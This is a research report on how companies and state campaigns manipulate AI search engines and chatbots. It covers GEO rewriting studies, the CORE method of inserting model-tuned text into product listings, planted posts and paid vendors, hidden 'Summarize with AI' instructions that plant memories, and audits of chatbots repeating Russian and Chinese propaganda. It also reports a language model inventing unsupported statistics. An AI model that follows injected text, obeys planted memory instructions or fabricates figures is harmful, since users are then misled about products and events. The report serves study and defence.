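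Generative engine optimization (GEO) firms commonly advise clients to add question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes and author details to their pages. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) studied what makes engines cite a page, partly by comparing pages within the same website so that a famous site's reputation wouldn't distort the result. It found that an engine turns a question into different searches each time it answers, and that engines mostly cite the top results in their own rankings, which differ from Google's and Bing's. A company can't see those searches or rankings, so even an expert would find it hard to control whether an engine cites a page.

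### What rewriting a page achieves

Research on GEO began with a more optimistic result. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, gave the field its name and proposed ways to measure how visible a source is in a written answer. Position in a list was no longer enough, because an engine may give one source a single clause and another a whole paragraph. Their simplest measure is the share of the answer's words that rest on the source:

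Imp_wc(c, r) = Σ_{s citing c} |s| / Σ_{all s} |s|

Here c is the cited source (not Wen and colleagues' ranking shifter), r is the answer, and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. If a sentence cites two sources, each gets half its words. A further version gives less weight to later sentences, which fewer people read:

Imp_pwc(c, r) = Σ_{s citing c} |s| · e^(−pos(s)/|S|) / Σ_{all s} |s|

The position of the sentence is pos(s), and |S| is the number of sentences. Suppose an answer has four sentences of 25 words each, and one page supports the first sentence while another supports the last. Each page supports 25% of the words, but after the adjustment the page cited first scores 0.195 and the page cited last scores 0.092, so the earlier citation counts about twice as much.

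Aggarwal and colleagues collected 10,000 questions and retrieved the top five Google results for each. They picked one result at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and asked GPT-3.5 to answer the question from the five pages. Adding quotations, references and statistics worked best, raising the page's visibility in the answer by up to 40%. This gain is relative, so a page that had supplied 20% of an answer would supply 28%. On Perplexity, a commercial engine, the gain reached 37%.

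These figures became the GEO industry's founding statistic, but they only cover a case where the rewritten page had already reached the top five and none of its competitors had rewritten theirs. A longer mention also isn't necessarily a better recommendation, since it may describe a product's faults.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested much the same kinds of rewriting on a stricter measure, whether the model cited the page earlier than before. It used more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, covering retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject tested with GPT-4o-mini produced a statistically significant improvement, all of them in shopping, and no method helped with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

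The largest average gain from rewriting was 0.36 places, for retail products. Moving an unchanged product description to the top of the passages given to the model raised it 2.77 places. Adding statistics, one of the most successful changes in the 2023 study, moved pages down by an average of 0.8 places on debate questions. Puerto and colleagues argue that the two studies don't really conflict, because a page can take up more of an answer without the model citing it any sooner. Their result is bad news for companies that pay to have their pages restyled, and it suggests that traditional SEO still matters, since engines start from a ranked set of pages.

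Puerto and colleagues tested only honest rewriting in fixed styles. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a more aggressive method, CORE, in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. CORE adds text to a product's listing and adjusts that text according to how a model responds. Some of the added text reads like a shopper's reasoning, and some imitates customer reviews.

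Jin and colleagues gave four models sets of ten products from Amazon's search results and tried to promote whichever product came last. Without CORE, that product never reached the top five, because the models largely kept Amazon's order. With the best version of CORE, it came first 80.3% of the time and reached the top three 86.6% of the time. Passage order therefore strongly influences the models' rankings, as Puerto and colleagues had found, but text fitted to the model can overcome that influence. Because Jin and colleagues supplied the listings themselves, their success rate measures g but not p.

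### Tests on live engines

Laboratory results might not carry over to commercial engines, which read whole web pages and use newer models. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by publishing pages for 80 invented brands. Each brand had six versions of one product, all with the same specifications. One version had a plain description and reviews, and five GEO methods, including CORE, each produced one of the others. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses of the six pages and asked for a ranking.

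If the wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time. CORE's version came first for 76.3% of brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini. These were recent models, including GPT-6, so the weakness has persisted through several generations of improvement.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, placed CORE's version first for only 2.6% of brands and ranked it 5.56 out of six on average. It placed the plain version first most often. Claude received the text directly instead of visiting the pages, but so did DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, which preferred CORE's version. A model that ignored the added text would rank that version around 3.5 on average, so Claude seems to have ranked it lower because of the text. An earlier model, Claude 4, was among the easiest to steer in Jin and colleagues' tests. The two results aren't quite comparable, because Jin and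 colleagues tuned their text to Claude itself, whereas Kong and colleagues tuned theirs mainly to OpenAI's models.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. Three of the researchers had also developed CORE, and they used ChatGPT's live rankings to improve its text before the final test. The results also changed with the order of the addresses. On Gemini, with equal prices, CORE came first for 82.5% of brands when the researchers shuffled the addresses separately for each brand, but for only 23.8% and 28.8% under two fixed orders. Order alone doesn't easily explain this gap. The three engines chose the same winner for only about half to two-thirds of brands, so text that wins on one engine may not win on another.

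The study also shows that honest advice can easily lead to deception. One of the five methods instructs a language model to add compelling statistics to the page. For all 80 products, the resulting description contained figures that the specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". A seller who has no statistics but asks a language model to add some will probably get false ones.

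Kong and colleagues supplied the addresses, so they did not test whether engines would find the pages on their own. Liu, Hong and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested this in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) by publishing posts on ordinary websites and waiting. They first put 120 questions to ten Chinese and Western engines and recorded 17,211 citations. Each engine relied heavily on certain sites, with the 20 most-cited sites supplying between 20.5% of citations (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Baidu's Wenxin). Many of these sites publish what their users write. The researchers tried to join 22 such platforms, and 15 had only low or medium barriers to both opening an account and posting.

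In April 2026 the researchers published 27 articles on nine platforms that the engines often cited. The articles covered three topics: an invented concept, an invented product, and an opinion about technology that people already discussed online. Each article contained distinctive made-up details so that the researchers could recognise their own material in an answer. They then questioned all ten engines daily for a week.

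| Topic | Engines that cited an article | Later answers that cited one | Later answers that repeated a planted detail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages include only answers from engines that cited an article during the week, starting from the day each engine first cited one. Across all engines and the full week, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. The 7.5% corresponds to the 20% in the invented calculation, since it counts answers that contained the planted material.

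### Why the invented concept got through

Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, noted that attempts on the other topics mostly failed. The most likely reason is competition from existing pages. People had already written a great deal about the opinion topic, whereas an engine searching for the made-up concept could find only the planted articles.

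The result for the invented product is harder to explain, because nobody had written about that either. The types of question may account for the difference. Questions about the concept began by asking for a definition, which only the planted articles could give. Those about the product began by asking what would suit a certain situation, then moved on to comparisons and whether to buy. Engines could answer these with real products, so the invented one had competition even though its name was new. Engines that cited the product's page also seldom repeated its planted details, which suggests that they had found better material for the answer. Liu and colleagues don't settle on a single cause, because the topic, the competition and the type of question all changed together.

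Their follow-up experiment shows that the result for the concept was not a fluke. They invented ten more topics, including products, places, foods and entertainment, and published three posts about each. At least one engine picked up nine of the ten. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post and 28.8% repeated a planted detail, both more than the 20% in the invented calculation. So the first experiment doesn't show that engines generally resist invented products.

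Where the researchers published also mattered. They wrote pairs of matching articles about little-known places and put one of each pair on a site that engines often cited and the other on one that engines rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared first every time. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 posts before any engine cited it, and a self-hosted blog with 40 posts got no citations within a week. Germain did much better with his own website, perhaps because he is an established journalist or because his subject had no competition.

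Publishing more articles increased citations with diminishing returns, from 24 for a topic with one article to 128 for a topic with 20. A manipulator can gain some influence by publishing more, though a single article on the right site may achieve more than dozens elsewhere. The right site also depends on the engine. The engines' most-cited sites overlapped little on average, although Google's AI and Grok shared eight of their top ten. One article is unlikely to reach everybody, which weakens the comparison with a single point of failure.

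None of these experiments tested a topic where good evidence was plentiful and a wrong answer would do harm, such as vaccine safety, because researchers avoid such topics for ethical reasons. The results are strong evidence that anyone can supply the answer on a topic about which little or nothing has been written. They are weaker evidence that contested topics are hard to manipulate, because nobody in these experiments spent a company's marketing budget trying to do so. Liu and colleagues expect that manipulating answers on heavily contested topics would take more posts, older accounts or more apparent engagement from readers, all of which a company could buy.

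### Companies that sell a place in the answer

On 15 March 2026, Chinese state television's annual consumer-rights broadcast exposed this trade to a national audience using a wristband that did not exist. A GEO service promoted the wristband, and within days major Chinese AI assistants were recommending it as the best in its category, according to *GEOHunter* (2026). This went further than Liu and colleagues' first test of an invented product, because the assistants actively recommended the wristband to shoppers who could have bought a real one. However, the broadcast chose a case that would make good television, and one success is little evidence of how often such services fail.

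*GEOHunter* also mapped a network that produces GEO content in China, where more than 700 million people had used generative AI by the middle of the year. The network produced between 4.5% and 20% of the pages that assistants cited, depending on how strictly pages are attributed to it. At the lower figure, 37% of answers with ten sources would cite at least one of these pages if they were spread evenly. They are more likely to cluster around products whose makers have paid, so most answers would cite none of them, but the answers to certain shopping questions would depend heavily on advertising. A citation also doesn't prove that the page is false or that it changed the recommendation.

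Buying such a service can be cheap. Liu and colleagues paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote a fictitious research technique. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had previously promoted unrelated businesses. Less than 90 minutes after the payment, ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, cited one of the posts and repeated the made-up details. This was a single purchase on a topic with no existing coverage, and it succeeded on one engine. It shows that the service can work but doesn't establish a success rate.

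The researchers also looked at how 13 GEO providers advertised themselves. Prices for Western customers ran from $29 to $2,500 a month. Most providers offered to track how often engines mentioned a client and to write or rewrite its pages, which can be honest work. Fewer offered to spread posts across outside platforms. By their own count, some had hundreds of clients.

The "Summarize with AI" links in Microsoft's 2026 report work more directly, using hidden instructions that can tell the reader's assistant to remember a company as a trusted source. In 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found more than 50 different instructions like this from 31 companies in 14 industries. These were ordinary businesses, not criminal groups. Microsoft counted attempts, so the numbers don't show how often assistants followed the instructions.

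An instruction stored in an assistant's memory can affect later conversations on other subjects. Someone who clicks such a link on a finance blog might ask for investment advice weeks later and get a recommendation for the blog's owner. A planted memory affects a person for longer than a planted page does, but it only reaches people who clicked the link. A planted page can influence people who have never visited the company's website. Neither method gives a company anything close to the control a provider has over every answer.

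This kind of promotion also gets around the rules on advertising. The US Federal Trade Commission requires companies to label paid advertisements, and a shopper can discount a result marked "Sponsored". A planted review carries no label, so when the engine turns it into a recommendation, the shopper may not know that a seller was involved. Wen and colleagues argue that this rewards the wrong companies, because a firm that hides its promotion in forum posts avoids the scepticism that a competitor's labelled advertisement invites. Google and the Chinese authorities have since introduced rules against some of these practices.

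### Why sellers manipulate even when it hurts them all

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, showed that rules may be necessary even if every seller would prefer an honest market. They built web pages for fictitious products and added text designed to make an engine favour one product or discredit its rivals. The attacks worked on commercial engines, including Bing and Perplexity. When several sellers attacked at once, the answers got worse for all of them.

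Economists call this situation a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose two companies sell similar cameras, and 100 shoppers ask an engine which camera to buy. The table uses invented numbers to show how many buy from the first company.

| | The rival is honest | The rival manipulates |
|---|---:|---:|
| The company is honest | 45 | 20 |
| The company manipulates | 70 | 35 |

Manipulating raises the company's sales from 45 to 70 cameras if the rival is honest, and from 20 to 35 if the rival also manipulates. The rival has the same incentive, so both manipulate and sell 35 cameras each, although they could have sold 45 each by staying honest. The other 30 shoppers get a confused answer and buy neither camera.

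Honest GEO has a milder version of this problem. As Puerto and colleagues let more competing sellers adopt the same rewriting methods, the average gain shrank steadily towards zero. One page can only move up a ranking if another moves down, so when all sellers improve their pages, they end up roughly where they started, minus what they spent. Shoppers may still benefit. If every maker of water filters clearly publishes its real test results, no maker gains much on the others, but the engine has better evidence, whereas invented results would make its evidence worse.

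The dilemma lasts only as long as manipulation raises sales. Kong and colleagues' test suggests this can change, because the text that came first on ChatGPT came last on Claude. If the engine in the camera example treated manipulated text as Claude did, a company that cheated against an honest rival might sell 15 cameras instead of 70, and would do better to stay honest and sell 45. A company that sells through several engines would have to weigh gains on one against losses on another. Most Western users are on ChatGPT and Google's services, and the manipulated text did well on both, so cheating could still be profitable.

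## Whether state campaigns reach answers through web search

A government that wants to plant a story abroad can use the same methods as a company promoting a product, and it usually has more money. But its stories are likely to be harder to plant. It was easiest to manipulate engines' answers about fictitious concepts and products, which no other pages covered, whereas propaganda is mostly about wars, elections and politicians, on which engines can find plenty of other pages. Since early 2025, several groups have tested how often chatbots repeat state falsehoods. Their headline figures range from 5% to 33%, largely because they asked different questions and counted different things.

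### The Pravda network

Much of the alarm about state campaigns began with the Pravda network. Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024 and attributed it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The European Union imposed sanctions on TigerWeb and its founder in 2025, but the network kept publishing. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes more than 150 sites carrying material in over 80 languages. As of March 2026, the sites drew mainly on the news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti, the news site Lenta, the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda and the broadcaster RT. The EU has banned several of these outlets, so republishing their material also gives Europeans a way around the bans.

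The American Sunlight Project's estimate of 3.6 million articles a year is rough, because output varied widely among the ten sites in its sample. Over 48 hours, the Guinea-Bissau site published three articles and the Serbian-language site 1,112. The true rate was probably higher, because the sample happened to omit some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than all ten sampled sites combined. By 8 August 2025 the network had published 5,089,708 articles, according to Myth Detector's *Pravda Network*.

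In February 2026, for example, the website of Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment, reported that President Volodymyr Zelensky had told Belgium's prime minister in a phone call that the situation at the front was "catastrophic". No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, which probably never took place. Twenty Pravda sites and nine Telegram channels repeated the story in a total of 11 languages. An engine searching for the call that day could have found twenty pages that appeared to confirm it, all based on one article.

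Researchers infer that the network's audience is software partly because so few people visit its sites. Viginum also found that the sites use SEO, which helps them reach chatbots because many chatbots find pages through search engines, though it also attracts people. Many of the sites offer an English version, so the same translated article can appear at dozens of addresses. A crawler may collect each copy as a separate page, even though the extra copies are of no use to a human reader. The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* provides more direct evidence that some Russian planners are targeting AI systems. It quotes leaked documents that set out a plan to "create an alternative information ecosystem" and to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine.

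Some people reach these sites through chatbots. Espreso, a Ukrainian broadcaster, reported that Claude supplied close to 10% of one Pravda site's visits from links on other sites. For the international site of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, ChatGPT and Claude together supplied about 6% of such visits, but each sent fewer than 5,000 people in three months. These numbers are tiny compared with the chatbots' audiences, but they leave out everyone who read an answer based on one of these pages without opening it.

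The network's claims can also reach engines through other people's websites. In *Link by link*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, found hundreds of outside web pages that link to the network. DFRLab had earlier found many such links on Wikipedia.

### Campaigns for China and Israel

China's covert campaigns include websites that pass for independent news outlets. Viginum found that employees of Chinese state media ran 13 of them. One, AmigoNews, published an article about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, which eight million people had supposedly signed. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reported that Microsoft's Copilot cited this article when NewsGuard asked it in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed. When NewsGuard asked the French company Mistral's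 chatbot about the petition in Mandarin, the chatbot confirmed the story and cited an openly state-run source, China's official news agency, Xinhua. Asked in English, the chatbot found no credible evidence of such a petition.

The best-documented attempt to buy influence over chatbots comes from Israel, an American ally. In September 2025, Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, registered his firm Clock Tower X under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments to disclose it. The firm had a $6 million contract to work for Israel until the end of the year, according to Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* quotes a clause in the contract about deploying websites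 and content to deliver "framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that he was using front websites to influence search results and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. He defended the work and stressed that he had disclosed it openly.

The FARA register lists Clock Tower X's filings as work for the State of Israel through Havas Media Germany, part of an international media group. An exhibit the firm filed in June names Havas Media Network as its foreign principal under a formal written contract (Clock Tower X, 2026). A December amendment had raised the contract's value to $9 million, according to Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026), and The Intercept (2026) later reported that the firm had received more than $15 million. The money also paid for advertising and a mass texting campaign, so Israel spent far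 less than the total on chatbots.

The filings are evidence that the campaign tried to change chatbots' answers, but they don't establish that any answers changed. The usual kind of audit might not detect a change, because auditors mostly test claims that they can prove false. Some of the campaign's material, according to Sludge, presented the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, as the inevitable outcome of a conflict that Iran had started in 1979, which is an interpretation of events.

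### What the audits counted

For NewsGuard's March 2025 audit, Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. They presented each claim in a neutral question, in a question that assumed it was true, and in a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Some of these requests included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. The 33.55% therefore includes answers to deliberate requests for misinformation as well as answers to ordinary questions.

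About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to a false Pravda story, and chatbots sometimes cited Pravda while debunking it. At least 95 of the false answers therefore contained no such link, so the number of false answers does not measure how many relied on the network. Two of the chatbots never gave sources, which may hide some of the network's influence, but a chatbot could also have found the stories in the original Russian outlets.

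For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, asking each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had debunked, and five concerned details so obscure that they appeared only in Pravda stories. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

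Only four of those 34 answers used the Pravda link to support the claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation, but about ten presented Pravda's version as one side of "conflicting reports". Readers of those answers might conclude that an invented event was really in dispute, and the 5% figure does not include this harm.

For *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), ISD researchers put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five European languages and counted citations rather than false claims. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source connected to the Russian state. Such a citation can be reasonable, for example when an answer cites the Russian foreign ministry for Russia's position. Only two of the links led to the Pravda network, while others led to RT, Sputnik and sites tied to Russian intelligence. Russia's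 established outlets can evidently reach answers without the network's help. Reporters Without Borders later found that most chatbots give users access to sanctioned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

The British think tank Demos studied a Russian operation called the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded in 2021 as a fake human rights organisation. Demos took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products, and asked five models about them in three languages. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reported that 16.6% of the answers endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them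 as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

Miller (2026), who led the research, reports in *AI Manipulation* that the 3,000 answers sampled cited the operation's material through 437 different links. He argues that the operation built its pages for machines, noting that 98% of those his team checked let AI crawlers extract unlimited text. This is weak evidence of intent, because websites are generally open to crawlers unless their owners restrict them. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about one time in six, but rejects the conclusion that Russia deliberately built the sites for AI.

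OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a developer-only model that OpenAI had since retired, not the public ChatGPT. Mistral also distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished product. The study is therefore better evidence of how models can treat such sources than of what most users read.

The table lists these audits alongside NewsGuard's comparison of English with Mandarin and the test by NPR and NewsGuard. Results are shares of answers. Dates for Alyukov and NPR are test dates, and the rest are publication dates.

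| Audit | Prompts | Systems | Languages | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 claims; neutral, leading and malign | 10 chatbots | English | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, mostly on narrow claims | 4 chatbots | English | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions; neutral, biased and malicious | 4 chatbots | Five European languages | Citing a Russian state source | 18% |
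| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | 10 claims; neutral and leading | 11 chatbots | English and Mandarin | Repeating the claim | 24% in English, 33% in Mandarin |
| Demos, in Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 claims from one operation | 5 models | English, French and German | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 claims; neutral and leading | 6 chatbots | English | Failing to debunk the claim clearly | About 25% |

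### Grooming or data voids

Alyukov and colleagues used their audit to test whether LLM grooming or data voids better explained the chatbots' errors. They reasoned that if grooming had worked, chatbots should have cited the Pravda network in answer to all kinds of questions. The chatbots cited it in 14 answers to NewsGuard's questions (9%) and 20 answers to the researchers' own obscure questions (13%), but in none of the 96 answers about well-known falsehoods.

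This is good evidence that Pravda's pages rarely displace reliable ones, but weaker evidence against grooming, because a campaign to influence retrieval would also succeed first on topics with little competition. A data void explains why an engine chose a bad page and grooming explains why someone put it there, so both can apply to the same answer. Copilot's citation of AmigoNews is an example, since international media seldom cover local Taiwanese politics and Chinese state employees had published a page on the subject. Lawfare distinguishes chatbots that accidentally pick up widely repeated stories from deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots, which matters for assigning blame even though the user gets the same false answer.

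The audit gives another reason to doubt the network's importance. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, but Copilot produced nearly all of those that cited Pravda. Gemini may have found the claims elsewhere or accepted the question's premise. Alyukov and colleagues couldn't fully rule out that chatbots had made up some of their answers, but thought this unlikely because several chatbots supported the same claims.

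Data voids can also close. In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Ukraine's Azov fighters had burned an effigy of Trump and why Zelensky had banned Trump's social network, Truth Social. Neither event happened, but four chatbots accepted the first claim and six accepted the second. An article from the University of Technology Sydney, UTS (2025), describes an informal retest that November, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers. The models may have improved, but there was also more coverage for them to find, partly because NewsGuard had publicised the claims. Such coverage is not yet available to someone who asks on the day a story appears.

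The audits therefore support a limited version of the grooming theory. State-backed pages reach answers through search, mostly where reliable pages are scarce, and the Pravda network accounts for only a small share of them. None of the audits can rule out a slower influence through training data, and DFRLab has found the network's pages in an archive that model developers use.

### How chatbots compared with search results

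Most audits test only AI systems, so they can't show whether someone would have done better with a list of links. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested both AI systems and search engines. For each of 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since the previous December, they wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the story was true, along the lines of "did this happen?" and "why did this happen?" NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with access to the web. NPR collected the results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex, along with AI summaries from the first three.

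NPR then checked whether each AI answer began correctly, analysed the claim or its sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none counted as a complete failure, and the rest were "muddled". Chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

For the comparison with search, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. A page of links failed if the only relevant results on it repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than pages of links, and AI summaries failed more often.

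The rule for links was generous, because a page passed if it had one relevant result that didn't repeat the falsehood, even if every other result was propaganda. NPR counted a result as relevant if it gave broader context about the people or events involved, so it didn't have to mention the false story. A general article about the monastery that Russia shelled could therefore have been enough to pass a page on which every other link blamed Ukraine.

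Suppose that 100 people search for a story, and six of the ten results on each page repeat the falsehood. The search engine never fails under NPR's rule, but if each person opens one result at random, about 60 people would read the false version. A chatbot that repeated the falsehood outright in 20 of 100 answers would score worse but mislead fewer people. But if most searchers recognised the bad sites and only ten people opened one, the search results would do less harm than the chatbot.

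The rule also makes chatbots look good because it excludes muddled answers. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, for instance, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published such a report, but a pro-Russian video had imitated it. Meta AI added only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. Morgan Wack, the Zurich researcher, told NPR that such caveats are better than none, but doubted that they excuse a response that repeats the disinformation first. Many readers would stop before reaching the caveat, so the share of chatbot answers that would mislead a hurried reader is probably somewhere between the complete-failure rate and the quarter that weren't clear debunks.

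The chatbots' answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them, so the chatbots seem to have done better by judging the sources after retrieving them, as when Gemini traced the story about the monastery to a Russian disinformation campaign. This didn't always work. Claude's failed answers cited state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did, perhaps because those sources misled it or because it had found nothing better.

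AI summaries did poorly overall, but the results differed widely between products. Google's summaries usually debunked the stories, Bing's usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions but Bing for fewer than half, so Bing's result is based on at most 14 summaries. Since Google has by far the largest audience, the average for the three products is a poor guide to what most people see.

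Google spokesperson Davis Thompson disagreed with the method, saying that many of the "failed" responses offered useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. The first objection is weak where a response opens by confirming a falsehood, because the reader has to discover the error in the links. The second is stronger, because thirty questions about propaganda can't establish how often ordinary users get false answers. They can still support a comparison between search engines and chatbots, since both were tested on the same questions.

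Chance could also have affected the results. For a share p measured on n independent answers, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a chatbot debunked the story in 75% of its 30 answers, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points, so its true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. For all 180 chatbot answers together, the calculated margin is six points. The real uncertainty is larger, because those answers cover only 15 stories and a different set might have been easier or harder. The test also used only stories that NewsGuard had already investigated. Falsehoods that no fact-checker has noticed may well be harder for an engine to reject, and this kind of test can't include them.

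### Why the percentages differ

Audits report different figures partly because they word their questions differently. In ISD's audit, 11% of answers to neutral questions cited a Russian state source, compared with 18% for biased questions and 24% for malicious ones. In one malicious prompt, a supposed journalist asked for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks. An auditor who uses more prompts like this will report a higher figure for the same chatbots.

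The headline figure also depends on how the auditor defines a bad answer. Demos reported that 16.6% of answers served the Russian operation's purposes. Adding the answers that didn't disclose that the source was under sanctions would raise the figure to 47.5%. Sadeghi and Blachez counted a claim as repeated even if the chatbot urged caution, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted it only if the chatbot confirmed the claim. Some of the gap between their rates of 33% and 5% must come from this difference, and some from NewsGuard's malign prompts.

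Language matters too, but probably less than the topic. Lin and Blachez tested five false claims about Taiwan and five about the West, and these are the shares of answers that repeated them:

| | English | Mandarin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claims about Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| Claims about the West | 15% | 25% |

The rate was higher in Mandarin than in English, by five points for Taiwan and ten for the West, though ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's chatbot did worse in English. It was also higher for Taiwan than for the West, by 18 points in English and 13 in Mandarin. NewsGuard thinks the likely reason is that few international outlets report Taiwan's local news, so Chinese state media dominate the available sources. The Mandarin figures average 31.5%, slightly below the published total of 33%, so small differences between the figures are weak evidence.

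ISD, by contrast, found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Euronews (2026) reported that, in research by the Policy Genome project, the language of a question affected how likely chatbots were to repeat propaganda about the war in Ukraine. These results may be compatible, because a question in Mandarin leads an engine towards a web that China censors, whereas all five of ISD's languages have a large independent press.

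Language may also affect answers that contain no false claim. Lin and Blachez searched for stock Chinese propaganda phrases, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", and found them in 7% of English answers and 18% of Mandarin ones. Most audits detect only falsehoods. By searching for these phrases, Lin and Blachez could also detect slanted framing, but only when the chatbot used the official wording.

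The date of an audit should also matter, because chatbots have improved quickly. They debunked 48% of the false claims in NewsGuard's March 2025 audit and about 75% in NPR's test 16 months later. Some of that rise is probably real progress, but NPR used no malign prompts and tested only the six most popular chatbots. Lin and Blachez also left malign prompts out of their headline figures and still found false claims in 24% of English answers in the same month as NPR's test. Across both languages, the rate ranged from 13% for ChatGPT to 40% for DeepSeek. They list old models such as Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0 among those tested, so their average may understate how well current engines do.

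### What real users' questions would add

All these audits begin with a falsehood and measure how often an engine fails when someone asks about it. To estimate how many false answers people actually receive, researchers would also need to know how often anyone asks:

false answers per day = Q × a × f

Here Q is the number of questions an engine answers each day, a is the share of them that concern a state falsehood, and f is the share of those that the engine gets wrong. The audits estimate only f. Suppose an engine answers a billion questions a day and f is 25%. The engine then gives 2,500 false answers a day if one question in 100,000 concerns such a falsehood, and 250,000 if one in 1,000 does. When Google says that NPR's questions are rare, it is making a claim about a, which it could support with its own records.

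Real questions would also show how people phrase them. ISD's overall figure of 18% gives equal weight to neutral, biased and malicious prompts. If 90% of real questions were neutral, 8% biased and 2% malicious, the same chatbots would cite Russian state sources in about 12% of answers:

(0.90 × 11%) + (0.08 × 18%) + (0.02 × 24%) ≈ 11.8%

These proportions are invented, and nobody outside the AI companies knows the real ones. Alyukov and colleagues have asked the companies to publish aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which could provide the real proportions without revealing anyone's conversations.

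The timing of questions may matter most. Interest in a false story probably peaks soon after it starts to spread, before journalists have examined it, whereas auditors usually ask after a fact-check exists. A dated sample of users' questions would show how many people ask during that early period, but if one question in 100,000 were relevant, researchers would need ten million to find about a hundred. It would be easier to search the records for stories that fact-checkers later exposed and score the answers people received before the fact-checks appeared.

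## Whether state propaganda gets into the models' training data

Most audits for state propaganda tested engines that could search the web. If an engine repeats a false story because its search found a Pravda page, the provider can block the site, but that doesn't remove what the model has already learned from its training data.

### From a web page to a model

Much training data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive that releases copies of roughly two billion web pages each month. Developers download the pages, strip out menus and other clutter, and filter the remaining text. The largest AI companies may crawl and filter the web differently, so outsiders can trace a text only through the open version of this process.

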